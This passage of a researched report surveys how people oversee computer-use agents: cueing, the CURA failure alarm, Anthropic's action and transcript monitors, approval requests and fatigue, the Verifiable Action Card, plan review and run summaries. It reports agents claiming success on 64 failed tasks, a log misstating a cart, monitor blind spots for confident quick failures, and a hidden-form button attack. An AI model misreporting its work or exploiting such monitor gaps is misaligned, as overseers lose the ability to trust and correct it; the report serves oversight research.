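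The likely reason is trust, since people kept looking around when the cues were sometimes wrong. Nobody should make an agent's highlights worse on purpose, but the result means that improving them has a drawback. If highlights have pointed to every problem for two months, an overseer has good reason to check only the highlighted parts, and a new kind of problem will then get less attention than it would without highlights.

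Wrong cues can mislead the viewer. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 people searched a room with 48 objects for a target they had just seen, either unaided or with cues in an augmented-reality headset that were occasionally wrong. As the title suggests, such cues can be hard to ignore even when they are wrong. On a checkout page, a misplaced outline could lead an overseer to examine a correct field while the agent submits the form.

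### From drones to an agent's screen

These findings would transfer to an agent's screen only under several conditions, the first being that software can recognise what deserves a highlight. On the drone display, this took one rule per icon, such as a battery below 10%, and every highlight was correct. No such threshold can identify a wrong date, so software has to compare the page with the user's instruction or estimate which actions are risky, and it will sometimes highlight the wrong thing or nothing. The terrain experiments are a better guide to this kind of imperfect highlighting than the drone display.

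The layout also has to stay still, or the software has to track its changes. The drone icons never moved and each had a box of 142 by 128 pixels, so matching gaze to an icon was easy. A web page scrolls, opens menus and reloads, and its elements can be small. In a monthly calendar, for example, 7 November 2026 is directly above 14 November. Jei and colleagues used a tracker with a stated accuracy of 0.3 degrees. On a desktop monitor like the one in the drone experiment, that is about 12 pixels, which is enough to tell two rows apart if each is 40 pixels high. With a less accurate tracker, or if the overseer shifts in her chair after calibration, the software could record a look at the 7th as a look at the 14th.

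Timing is harder in a live view than in a recording. People who knew that a yellow icon meant trouble still needed 1.33 seconds on average to respond to it. The museum's calendar stays on the screen for only about one second after the click, so a system that waits three seconds before deciding that the viewer missed something would react after the calendar had gone. The agent would have to pause, or the software would have to keep a picture of the calendar on the screen. In a recording, the player can freeze the frame until the viewer has looked at the date.

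Problems also have to be common enough for people to stay alert to the cues. In the drone experiment, critical situations occurred in four out of five intervals, or more than three times a minute. An overseer may watch dozens of runs without an error, and when errors are that rare, most highlights will be false alarms unless the software is very accurate. Suppose one run in 50 has a problem, and the software highlights 96% of the problems but also something harmless in 5% of the sound runs. Over 1,000 runs it marks about 19 problems and 49 harmless things, so nearly three in four highlights are false alarms, which the drone participants never had to deal with.

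Finally, these highlights help only if looking at a detail is enough to judge it. A drone viewer who sees "Off" under a rotor needs no other information, but an overseer who sees "7 November" on a ticket must also have the right date in mind. The software could prompt her to type the date she wants before it shows her the agent's choice. This takes a few seconds, requires no eye tracker, and shows what she has in mind more directly than her gaze does.

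## Choosing which moments to show

Asking the overseer to type the date she wants is reasonable for one museum ticket, since it takes a few seconds, but it isn't practical for an organisation that runs thousands of agents at once. People there never see most of what the agents do, so software has to choose which moments to show them. Some of the evidence on how well it chooses comes directly from runs of computer-use agents, but hardly any of it measures whether people caught more errors as a result.

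### Too much to watch

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that about 30,000 of its agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. If one person could follow ten live views at once, watching them all would take 3,000 people. Much of this work is probably coding rather than clicking, but watching on-screen work at that scale would pose the same staffing problem.

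Software therefore does nearly all of the watching. One monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a second monitor that examines transcripts afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, go to a person. Neither article gives the share of flagged transcripts that contain real problems, so it is unclear how many of those never reach a person.

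Single runs can also be long. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the 99.9th percentile for how long Claude Code works before it stops for the user rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The median was about 45 seconds, so length is a problem in only a small share of runs.

The software should pick out key actions, the steps whose correctness or consequences call for the overseer's judgement. In the museum run, choosing the date and paying are key actions, but dismissing the cookie notice isn't.

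### Fixed rules

The simplest method is a list of steps that the software always shows, such as payments, deletions and outgoing messages. The overseer knows exactly what the list covers, and it works the same way every time. But in the museum run, a rule for payments would show her only the "Pay" step, several steps after the click on 7 November, and she would see that click only if someone had also written a rule for dates. If rules were added for every kind of choice, the software would eventually show her most of the run.

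Rules can also flag signs of trouble. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) considered one for detecting agents stuck in a loop. It applied when the same three actions in a row had occurred at least three times over more than 40 steps, and at most eight of the last 20 actions were new. The rule matched the researchers' manual reviews on 12 of 15 long runs. It wrongly flagged legitimate repetitive work, such as formatting table cells one at a time, and missed agents that kept switching between different wrong approaches.

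An even cruder rule is to call in a person whenever a run reaches a certain number of steps. Kumar and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method, and it did surprisingly well.

### An alarm that adds up the evidence

In the study of CURA (Certified Runtime Alarms for Computer-Use Agents), researchers ran an agent based on qwen3.7-plus on 361 tasks from OSWorld, the test of desktop work. It fully solved 290 and failed 71. In 64 of the failures, the agent finished by claiming success. Six other runs reached the limit of 100 steps, and a content filter stopped the last one. The agent never admitted failure, so an overseer who opened only the runs in which it did would have missed all 71.

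The agent's instructions were partly responsible. They told the agent to declare failure only for unrecoverable errors and not to second-guess an earlier check of whether the task was possible. That check wrongly passed seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the agent correctly concluded in its reasoning that the task was impossible but deferred to the check. A much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure 142 times on the same 361 tasks.

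CURA ignores what the agent claims at the end and looks for signs of struggle along the way. It makes no calls to a language model. After each step it does the following:

1. It takes six measurements. These are how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "different approach"; how unusual the step's timing, length and effect on the screen are for that type of action; how far the new screen differs from a prediction based on successful runs; how much text the agent produced; how its time is spread over the screens it has visited; and how new the current screen is.
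2. It expresses each measurement as a number of standard deviations from its usual level in successful runs. It reverses the sign for screen novelty, since a lack of new screens is the bad sign, and adds the six numbers to get a step score, S.
3. It updates a running total, W:

W = max(0, previous W + S − 0.5)

4. It raises an alarm if W reaches a threshold.

This running total is a CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Subtracting 0.5 makes W shrink during ordinary steps, and the floor at zero prevents a smooth start from offsetting later odd steps. In the main test, the threshold was 16.97. A step with a score of 3.5 adds 3 to W, so six such steps in a row set off the alarm. After a single odd step, W would return to zero within six ordinary ones.

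To set the threshold, the researchers first chose the highest false-alarm rate they would accept, such as an alarm in 10% of successful runs. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it in stages. At each stage, they used successful runs that hadn't helped establish the usual levels to test whether the data ruled out a false-alarm rate above the limit. They stopped at the first threshold that failed the test and kept the one before it. This procedure keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit with 95% confidence, as long as future runs resemble those used to set the threshold. It needs no examples of failure, but it doesn't guarantee any particular hit rate.

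At the 10% setting, CURA caught 42.3% of the failures, with a false-alarm rate of 0.066. The table gives the published rates as numbers of runs and compares CURA with two simpler alarms that the researchers calibrated the same way. One adds up only the amount of text the agent produces, and the other goes off at a fixed step.

| Alarm | 5% setting | 10% setting | 20% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURA | 20 failures caught, 7 false alarms | 30 caught, 19 false | 43 caught, 46 false |
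| Amount of text | 19 caught, 8 false | 24 caught, 20 false | 27 caught, 46 false |
| Step count | 13 caught, 8 false (step 74) | 24 caught, 20 false (step 40) | 33 caught, 42 false (step 26) |

At the 10% setting, CURA's six measurements therefore caught six more of the 71 failures than simply calling someone at step 40, a modest gain that grew to ten at the 20% setting. The researchers set the thresholds on the same successful runs used in the table. When they repeatedly held back fresh runs for testing, CURA's rates at the 10% setting were nearly the same, with 41% of failures caught and false alarms in 5.6% of successful runs.

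For the failures it caught, CURA raised the alarm a median of 31 steps before the end. The median failed run lasted 23 steps, so the alarm must mostly have caught the long ones. An alarm can also come well before the end of a run but after the harm. For example, an agent could send an e-mail to the wrong person at step 10, then struggle with something else until step 60, setting off the alarm at step 29. An overseer who opens the recording at the alarm may therefore have to rewind some way to find out what went wrong. CURA's signals also couldn't distinguish failures that a better plan would have fixed from those it wouldn't.

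The alarm worked best where agents struggled for a long time. It caught 17 of the 28 failures in tasks that used several applications, but only two of nine in the browser and none of the five in documents and the media player. In the failures it missed, the agent typically stopped quickly, repeated little and confidently claimed success. The museum purchase, with 25 actions and no hesitation, looks much like these failures. In one document task, the agent smoothly carried out a wrong plan, and its behaviour showed no sign of the error. Kumar and colleagues recommend a separate check when the agent claims to have finished.

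The threshold also stops being valid when the agent changes. After the researchers replaced the planning model with a stronger one, the false-alarm rate tripled. An organisation would therefore have to recalibrate the alarm whenever it changes models, which may happen every few months.

In this study, another AI model, Claude Opus 5, responded to the alarms instead of people. The researchers reran 70 of the failed tasks this way. The alarm went off in 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. Some of those 23 might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

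### Predicting when a person would step in

Software could also learn from the moments when people have intervened before. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents CowCorpus, a dataset of 400 runs in which 20 people each did 20 web tasks with CowPilot, a browser agent that they could pause or override at any step. Ten tasks, such as finding nutritionist jobs in Ohio, were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten.

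Participants stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck, or couldn't handle part of a page, such as a captcha. They also stepped in over preferences they hadn't stated. For example, someone who had asked for toothpaste might not realise they cared about the brand until they saw the agent choose one. Some participants almost never intervened, some intervened often, some took over late and finished the task themselves, and some corrected the agent early and handed control back.

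The researchers then trained models to predict whether the person would intervene at a given step, based on the page, the history of the run and the agent's proposed action. They left out the group that never intervened. People had intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set. F1 again combines recall and precision, here for interventions.

| Method | Steps predicted correctly | F1 for interventions |
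|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always ask | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 0.286 |
| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 0.264 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 0.302 |

Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4–63.4 percentage points over the same models before training. Gemma's accuracy was very low before training because it predicted far too many interventions. After training, it predicted no more steps correctly than a rule that never asks the user anything.

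The two scores together imply that the trained Gemma asked for the user 16 times, was right eight times, and missed 29 interventions. Its hit rate was therefore about 22%, and its false-alarm rate about 4%. Its requests were much better timed than if it had asked at every step, but it missed most of the moments when people wanted control.

The researchers also put trained models into a live agent, which involved the user only when the models predicted the user would intervene. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated CowPilot. Only four of the 16 had used both systems. The questions covered effort, control and whether the agent matched the user's preferences, so the higher ratings don't show that people caught more mistakes.

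A more basic limitation of this approach, which a better model wouldn't remove, is that the training data record when people intervened, not when they should have. If nobody notices the click on 7 November, the data label that step as one where the agent should carry on, and the model learns not to flag similar steps. It is therefore least likely to learn to catch silent errors. The approach still has an advantage over CURA with unstated preferences, because an agent that picks the wrong toothpaste may show no sign of struggle.

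### Text that needs an edit, and text that looked unlikely

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) provides indirect evidence about what software should mark. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an interface for overseeing coding agents, cites it in arguing that an interface should be selective about what it shows. In the 2023 study, 30 programmers tried to correct three short programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model. Each person worked on one program without marks and two with different kinds of marks, with up to ten minutes for each program.

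The first kind marked text that programmers were likely to edit. The researchers had given the same programs to other programmers and marked whatever at least four out of six had changed. The second kind marked text that Codex had given a low probability when it wrote the program. Both kinds covered about 200 characters across the three programs.

People took 8.6 minutes on average with the likely edits marked, 9.6 minutes with the improbable text marked and 9.3 minutes without marks. The difference between marking likely edits and marking nothing narrowly missed statistical significance. Their programs passed 50% of the tests with likely edits marked, 30% with improbable text marked and 38% without marks, but these differences could be chance. Many people ran out of time, which makes both measures less precise.

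Programmers left 35% of the text likely to be edited unchanged when it was marked, compared with 54% when it wasn't. Marking improbable text hardly changed what they did with it.

Improbable text is often good. When a model names a new variable, it has many reasonable options, so each gets a low probability. A model can also give a mistake a high probability, as an agent may when it misreads a calendar. Kumar and colleagues found that the probabilities of a computer-use agent's words predicted failure no better than the length of the run did.

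The better marks had an unusual advantage because the researchers had already watched people repair those exact programs, which is close to having an answer key. Software that monitors an agent on an unfamiliar website has to generalise from other tasks. The CowCorpus models had to do this too, and they were much less successful.

There was little sign that the marks distracted programmers from the rest of the code. When likely edits were marked, programmers left about 87% of the unmarked text unchanged. By a rough calculation from the published averages, they left nearly the same share of that text unchanged when nothing was marked. In one program, however, deleting the single marked character was enough to pass the tests but left a rare case wrong. Three of the nine people who saw the mark submitted that incomplete fix, as did five of the 21 who didn't. Those who saw the mark submitted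 it sooner. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of overreliance, although the numbers are too small to tell.

### How many marks are worth opening

Two invented examples show how these rates affect an overseer. In the first, an agent takes 300 steps, of which three are key actions. The software marks key actions with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

- Correct marks: 3 × 0.90 = 2.7
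- False marks: 297 × 0.05 = 14.9

The overseer gets about 18 marks, and only 15% of them are useful. But if each step takes ten seconds to check, she spends three minutes on the marks instead of 50 minutes on the whole run, and still sees nearly all the key actions. For half the marks to be useful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%. Raising the hit rate to 100% would barely increase the share of useful marks, because there are only three key actions to find.

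The second example is about problems, and includes those the software doesn't mark. Let r be the share of problems that it marks, m the overseer's hit rate on marked problems and u her hit rate on unmarked ones. The share she catches in total is:

r × m + (1 − r) × u

Suppose the software marks half of the problems. A reviewer catches 80% of those but only 10% of the others, because she has come to rely on the marks. Her total is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%. If she would have caught 50% without any marks, she does worse with the software. It would have to mark 57% of the problems for her to catch 50% again. If she kept searching the unmarked parts as carefully as before, and caught 50% of the problems there, the same software would raise her total to 65%.

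Experiments with cued targets suggest that u can fall, but nobody has measured m and u for people overseeing computer-use agents. CURA's results put r at 42%. If an overseer opens only the runs that set off the alarm, u is zero, and she can catch at most 42% of the failures, even if she judges every run she opens correctly. An overseer who watched every run and caught half of the failures would do better. But nobody can watch every run of 30,000 agents, so the realistic alternative is to check a few runs at random, which would miss almost all of the failures.

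A random check is still useful alongside the alarm. In the CURA experiment, 41 of the 312 runs that the alarm didn't flag had failed, so a random sample of 50 unflagged runs would contain six or seven failures on average. By reviewing that sample carefully, an overseer could estimate how many failures the alarm misses, which she couldn't learn from the flagged runs.

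## Pauses and approval requests

Alarms and random samples determine what the overseer looks at, but the agent may keep working while she looks. If the software also pauses the agent, she has to decide whether it may continue. One experiment with 48 people gives direct evidence on how such oversight works for computer-use agents. Most of the other evidence is indirect and comes from coding agents, which ask permission to run commands, or from a test in which a program played the overseer.

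### Who gets asked, and about what

Microsoft documents a preview feature called human supervision in Copilot Studio, a tool that companies use to build agents. The feature lets a computer-use agent stop and ask a person for confirmation or more information.

The AI model decides when to request approval. Microsoft warns that the model may fail to ask when a person would want it to, and may ask unnecessarily, so customers shouldn't treat the requests as a fail-safe. The museum agent would probably have failed to ask. Its trace contains "select 14 November" and the website accepted the click, so it had no reason to ask about the date.

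A fixed rule is more predictable. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. This rule would stop the museum agent at the payment. The choice of 7 November is easy to undo until then, so it wouldn't trigger a separate request. The request before payment therefore has to show the earlier choices that payment makes final, including the date.

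Copilot Studio sends the reviewer its request in an Outlook e-mail, with the agent's question, the names of the agent and the tool, a deadline and a link to the activity record. The reviewer types "Yes", "No" or the missing information into a box. Microsoft's list of the e-mail's main contents doesn't include a screenshot, so a reviewer who answers from the inbox may be relying on the agent's description of the page. Reviewers can also open the activity record and answer there, if their organisation has turned that option on.

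The request goes only to the person who made the tool. If someone in IT made the ticket-buying tool, they get the e-mail about the museum and may not know which Saturday their colleague wants. Microsoft tells reviewers not to reply with passwords or card numbers, because the model may generate inappropriate requests and the organisation may store the answers where others can read them.

### Yes, no, always, or no answer

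The simplest requests let the user either allow or deny an action. Osaurus' *Computer Use* describes a card with a button for each choice. The card shows the app, the action, what the agent will click and any text it is about to type. For the museum ticket, such a card might accurately show a click on "Pay" but leave out the date.

Some products add a third choice, which is to allow similar actions from now on. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends tying each such permission to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and either excluding riskier operations or asking about them again at intervals. An overseer who allows payments of up to €20 on the museum's website saves a few clicks, but one who allows any payment no longer reviews any later purchase.

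The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. In Copilot Studio, the agent stays paused until the deadline and then stops. AWS warns that without a time limit or a fallback, agents can wait indefinitely for an absent reviewer. Stopping is usually the safer choice, though it can leave a job half done. For example, if an agent has cancelled a hotel booking and its request for permission to make a new one expires overnight, the traveller has no room.

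### Preventing errors and correcting them

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of organising oversight in a live web environment with 48 participants. The strategies differ in who holds control (delegation structure) and in whether the person gets involved step by step or through a plan (engagement level).

Judging by their names, two of the strategies involve step-by-step oversight. A risk-gated agent works alone until it reaches a step that seems risky, while action confirmation has the agent ask before it acts. The other two, supervisory co-execution and the structurally enriched strategy, appear to be plan-based, letting the person address the course of the task as well as single clicks.

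Under the plan-based strategies, agents took fewer problematic actions, and people encountered them less often. The choice of strategy had a less reliable effect on whether people corrected these actions once they were visible, with weaker gains in successful intervention.

These results concern different stages of oversight. Prevention means that the agent never takes the problematic action. Recognition means that the overseer realises a step needs her judgement, and correction means that she then stops or repairs it. An invented example shows why the stages need separate counts:

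| In 100 runs | Step-by-step approval | Plan review |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic actions | 40 | 20 |
| Recognised by the overseer | 20 | 10 |
| Corrected | 16 | 8 |
| Left uncorrected | 24 | 12 |

Plan review halves the number of uncorrected errors here because it halves the number of problematic actions. Overseers correct 40% of those actions with or without it. A company that looked only at the last row might conclude that its reviewers had become more alert, and then rely on them to catch errors that no plan prevents.

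Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings suggest that people often fail to intervene because they don't recognise that a risky moment requires judgement. The controls they had also affected whether they intervened, but a "Stop" button doesn't help someone who sees a risky click on a calendar as an ordinary one.

The weaker result for correction is also harder to interpret than the result for prevention. Researchers can measure correction only when an error occurs, so the strategies that prevent the most errors provide the fewest cases. The remaining errors may also be harder to correct if plan review removes the obvious ones. With 48 participants and four strategies, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in correction.

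Participants did not consistently rate any strategy above the others. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context. Chen and colleagues conclude that maximising human involvement doesn't by itself make oversight effective, which fits their results. An overseer who approves 25 clicks is more involved than one who reads a plan, but may prevent fewer problems.

### A mislabelled button

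An overseer can read a request carefully and still approve the wrong action if the request misdescribes it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page's only button is labelled "Save draft", but pressing it sends 5,000 to an attacker's address, as specified in the form's hidden fields.

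Whoever builds a web page writes both a button's label and the form it submits, and the two don't have to match. If the software takes its description from the label, the user may approve "Save draft" when the button does something else. A summary written by the AI model is no safer, because the model has read the same page and may have been influenced by instructions hidden in it.

The Verifiable Action Card is a request that the browser builds from the action itself. It works as follows:

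1. The software marks the text that the agent reads as coming from the user or from the page.
2. Before the agent submits a form, the software reads the form's contents directly. It looks for the type of action, the receiving website, the recipient, the amount and any attached file.
3. It compares these details with the user's instruction. An outside recipient or an amount that the user never mentioned makes the action high-risk. So does any attempt to submit something when the user asked only for information.
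4. It shows the details on a card in the browser's own frame, where the web page can't change or cover them. "Deny" is the default.
5. As the browser sends the form, the software checks the recipient and amount again. If either has changed since the user approved it, the software stops the action.

The last check deals with pages that show one recipient while the user is deciding and substitute another after she clicks "Approve".

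Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 purpose-built pages, 13 with attacks and 11 with legitimate tasks. The table covers 293 trials with five language models, but two of the models account for 248 of those trials.

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Requests per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Request based on the button's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
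| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card without the marks from step 1 | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

A program played the user in place of a person and followed a different rule for each kind of request. With the ordinary request, it refused only if the description named an alarming action that the task didn't mention. With the card, it refused every action marked as high-risk. The 0% therefore means that the software marked or blocked every attack in the set. It doesn't measure how many people would heed the warning, and Irshad and colleagues call for a study with real users to find out.

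They also attribute the whole gap between 72% and 0% to the more faithful description. The experiment doesn't isolate the description's effect, because the card also had the final check and a risk warning that the simulated user always obeyed. A fairer comparison would show people the true recipient and amount without a warning, and count how many noticed that something was wrong.

The card blocked none of the legitimate tasks, but the researchers had designed those tasks so that a correctly working card would let them through. Real instructions are vaguer. For example, the woman who wants a museum ticket never mentioned a price, so the rule in step 3 would mark her normal payment as high-risk. After a dozen such purchases, she would probably approve the next one without much thought.

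The card could work well for the theatre ticket. The man asked for a ticket at €42, and if the form contains the total of €46.90 in a field that the software recognises, the card marks the amount as one he never mentioned. He still has to work out that the difference is insurance. For the museum ticket, the card would show the right website and price but not the wrong Saturday, because it has no entry for dates. Adding one would fix this case, but hotel bookings, prescriptions and job applications all have other details that matter.

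The agent in these tests read the page's structure. For an agent that works from screenshots, the software would first have to find the button and its form. Irshad and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

### When approving becomes a habit

A faithful description helps only if someone reads it. Irshad and colleagues cite decades of research in which security warnings failed because people had grown used to them or misunderstood them. Psychologists call the first problem habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly reports that users of Claude Code, which at the time asked by default before it ran commands or changed files, gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

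Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users grant 97% of approval requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Most commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, and if 97% are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

According to the website Hyrax, Anthropic found that people in a test blocked 143 of 1,053 known dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall during a session.

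Fatigue explains only a small part of this failure, although Hyrax presents the result as a precise measurement of approval fatigue. Even early in a session, reviewers blocked only 17% of the dangerous commands. Had they kept up that rate throughout, they would have blocked about 179 and still missed 874. They may have already formed the habit of approving commands over months of using such tools, or they may not have understood the commands. Breaks would help with the decline during a session, but not with commands that people can't interpret.

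Anthropic used its comparison to justify letting the classifier replace most approval requests by default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, but that decision also depends on the false-alarm rates. The results are also only indirect evidence about on-screen agents, because a request such as "Pay €18" is much easier to understand than a line of code.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports involving agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, often because users had switched requests off to avoid answering hundreds per session. Another cause, in 31 reports, was requests that gave users too little information. For example, approving the command "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code that file contains. The reports illustrate how review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because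 people mostly report trouble.

Clicking through some approval requests without close review may be reasonable. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched agents more or less closely depending on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. But dangerous requests often look routine, so someone who closely reviews only the requests that seem risky may miss them.

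In the Operator study, Tang and colleagues found that people examined almost every action they were asked about, but each person supervised only eight runs, hardly enough to form a habit. Nobody has yet followed overseers of computer-use agents through 500 requests.

Making the approval request larger or redder is unlikely to be enough. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues that found an interruption helps only if it gets people to think about the decision. Asking the museum visitor to type the date she wants would do that, but this works better for the one payment in each purchase than for every click before it.

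### Reviewing the plan

An agent can ask for approval less often by asking about a whole plan. Based on interviews with developers, Dhanorkar and colleagues classify planning with the agent as preventive oversight, because the person can redirect the work before anything goes wrong.

Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, and infers that they read plans carefully. The difference could also arise because a plan contains many decisions. If a plan had 16 decisions and a user had the same 3% chance of objecting to each, she would reject about 39% of plans without reading them any more carefully than single requests. Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about the task.

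*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model writes a step-by-step plan for on-screen work. The user can edit the steps before she approves the plan and the agent starts. If something goes wrong later, she can edit the remaining steps, type a correction or draw on the screenshot to show the agent where to click. Plover then proposes a new version of the remaining steps, which she can compare with the old one before accepting it. Completed steps stay unchanged, so a correction near the end doesn't restart the job.

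Plover also checks whether the agent is stuck. If the agent keeps repeating the same actions while the screen hardly changes, Plover stops it, marks the step as failed and proposes a way to recover.

Six people tried an early prototype. All found drawing on the screenshot more precise than words alone for pointing to a place on the screen, though several weren't sure how their marks would affect the plan. They also struggled to understand a proposed plan accurately before it ran, which is a problem because the method depends on people judging plans in advance.

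For the main evaluation, the researchers chose 38 desktop and browser tasks that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reportedly failed. Plover first attempted them without help and fell short on 26. The paper's first author then supervised new attempts at those 26 and intervened about twice per task. Seventeen succeeded completely, six improved to a partial success and three still failed.

Venkatesan and colleagues describe this as an upper bound on what such corrections can achieve. Unlike an ordinary overseer, the first author knew the system well and knew that the tasks were difficult. Some attempts might also have succeeded without her. Working alone, Plover had just completed 12 tasks from the list of reported failures, so a fairer test would include a second unaided attempt at the other 26.

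Most of the successes support correcting an agent during a run more than reviewing its plan beforehand. Typed guidance helped resolve 11 cases, and drawings and Plover's own recovery steps each helped with nine. The evidence for early review comes mainly from the failures. In two of the three tasks that nobody could rescue, a bad initial plan had led to further errors, and by the time those errors were visible, small corrections no longer worked.

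However, a bad plan can be hard to spot, because each step can look sensible even when the plan leaves something out. In a separate test of 25 tasks without human help, the agent could carry out 97% of the planned steps, but the plans covered only 62% of the phases in the reference runs. The 62% is a rough figure because a language model wrote the task descriptions by working backwards from recorded clicks, and some descriptions may have been too vague to produce the same phases.

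Venkatesan and colleagues accept that reading and editing plans may take more effort than a short, routine task deserves. They also worry that a visible plan could make people too confident that the work is going well. The developers in Dhanorkar's interviews already took the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done.

Plan review takes little effort and could prevent the theatre ticket error, because the man can add "untick any extras" before the agent starts. It can't prevent the museum error, which happens after the woman has approved a correct plan. To catch that error, she needs another approval request just before the payment, showing the date taken from the page.

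## Reviewing a finished run

If nothing stopped the agent before it paid, the woman can still find the wrong date afterwards, perhaps early enough to exchange the ticket. In a study of 12 people who used a web agent, eight preferred to do something else while it ran and review its work afterwards. Researchers have since tried several ways of presenting a finished run to someone who didn't watch it. The tests with web agents provide direct evidence about people overseeing such agents, but none had more than 14 participants. Another test used agents that write code, so its evidence is indirect.

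### Text steps linked to screenshots

Most of this work uses a research interface from Microsoft, which *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The interface has a list of the user's tasks next to the usual text and browser panels. The agent first proposes a plan, which the user can edit. Once the user accepts it, each step becomes a banner in the text panel, with the agent's individual actions underneath. When the agent completes a step, the interface collapses those actions, and the user can reopen them later.

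The interface takes screenshots at regular intervals, and an icon next to an action opens the matching screenshot. The run ends with a final answer and any files the agent produced. The reviewer can then ask follow-up questions, and if one requires more work, the agent makes a new plan.

In the museum run, a reviewer who opened the screenshot from the icon next to "select 14 November" would see the error only if the screenshot was taken after the agent's click.

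She can also get a small hint from the length of a run. On a set of web tasks, Magentic-UI took a median of 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed, probably because in the failed runs it tried several approaches before giving a wrong answer. But the two ranges overlap, and the museum run took three minutes, which is between the two medians.

### Pizza, tuna and an aquarium

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. They had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe website, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the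 plan, take over the browser or try again.

Excluding attempts that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task. These are joint failures of the agent and the person. They don't give a hit rate, the share of errors that people caught, because they leave out errors that people caught and repaired during the run.

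One error in the aquarium task comes closer to testing whether people notice mistakes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got to the right answer.

The wrong pizza order was a typical silent error. A participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the agent's log listed three items as added. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items. With the recipes, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the site's appetizer section, although the heading was visible.

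Some people noticed a problem but accepted it. One realised that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another saw that one of six recipes was missing and thought five were probably enough.

The aquarium task also had more than one defensible answer. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching. The researchers accepted such default choices unless the participant had specified something else, so they would have counted even more errors under a stricter standard.

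The agent's assumption about residence seems to have come from the website's design. On the aquarium's site, visitors have to tick a box to claim the residents' price, and the agent consistently assumed that the user was not a resident. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that she was a resident. As with the ticket insurance, the assumption did not appear in the trace as a step that a reviewer could question.

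Mozannar and colleagues also report on 12 people who did nearly the same three tasks, and several quotations match. These are apparently the same sessions, so they shouldn't count as a second study. Mozannar and colleagues add that only five of the 12 agreed they would like to use the system frequently.

### Three shorter accounts of a run

Nine participants complained that the plans, reasoning or screenshots were wordy, repetitive or hard to understand. Five asked for screenshots with the relevant parts of the page marked. In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tested three shorter accounts of a finished run, each linked to marked screenshots.

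The flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. For the museum ticket, it might run from "Open museum site" through "Choose date" and "Choose time" to "Pay". Clicking a box shows the screenshot for that step.

The citation design shows a short paragraph that gives the answer and explains how the agent reached it. Some phrases are underlined links that open the supporting screenshot.

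One part of the specification lists the user's requirements, such as "one adult ticket" and "Saturday 14 November", with a tick next to each one the agent met. Another part lists assumptions, the choices that affected the result but that nobody had specified. For the aquarium, one assumption might be that the family doesn't live in Washington.

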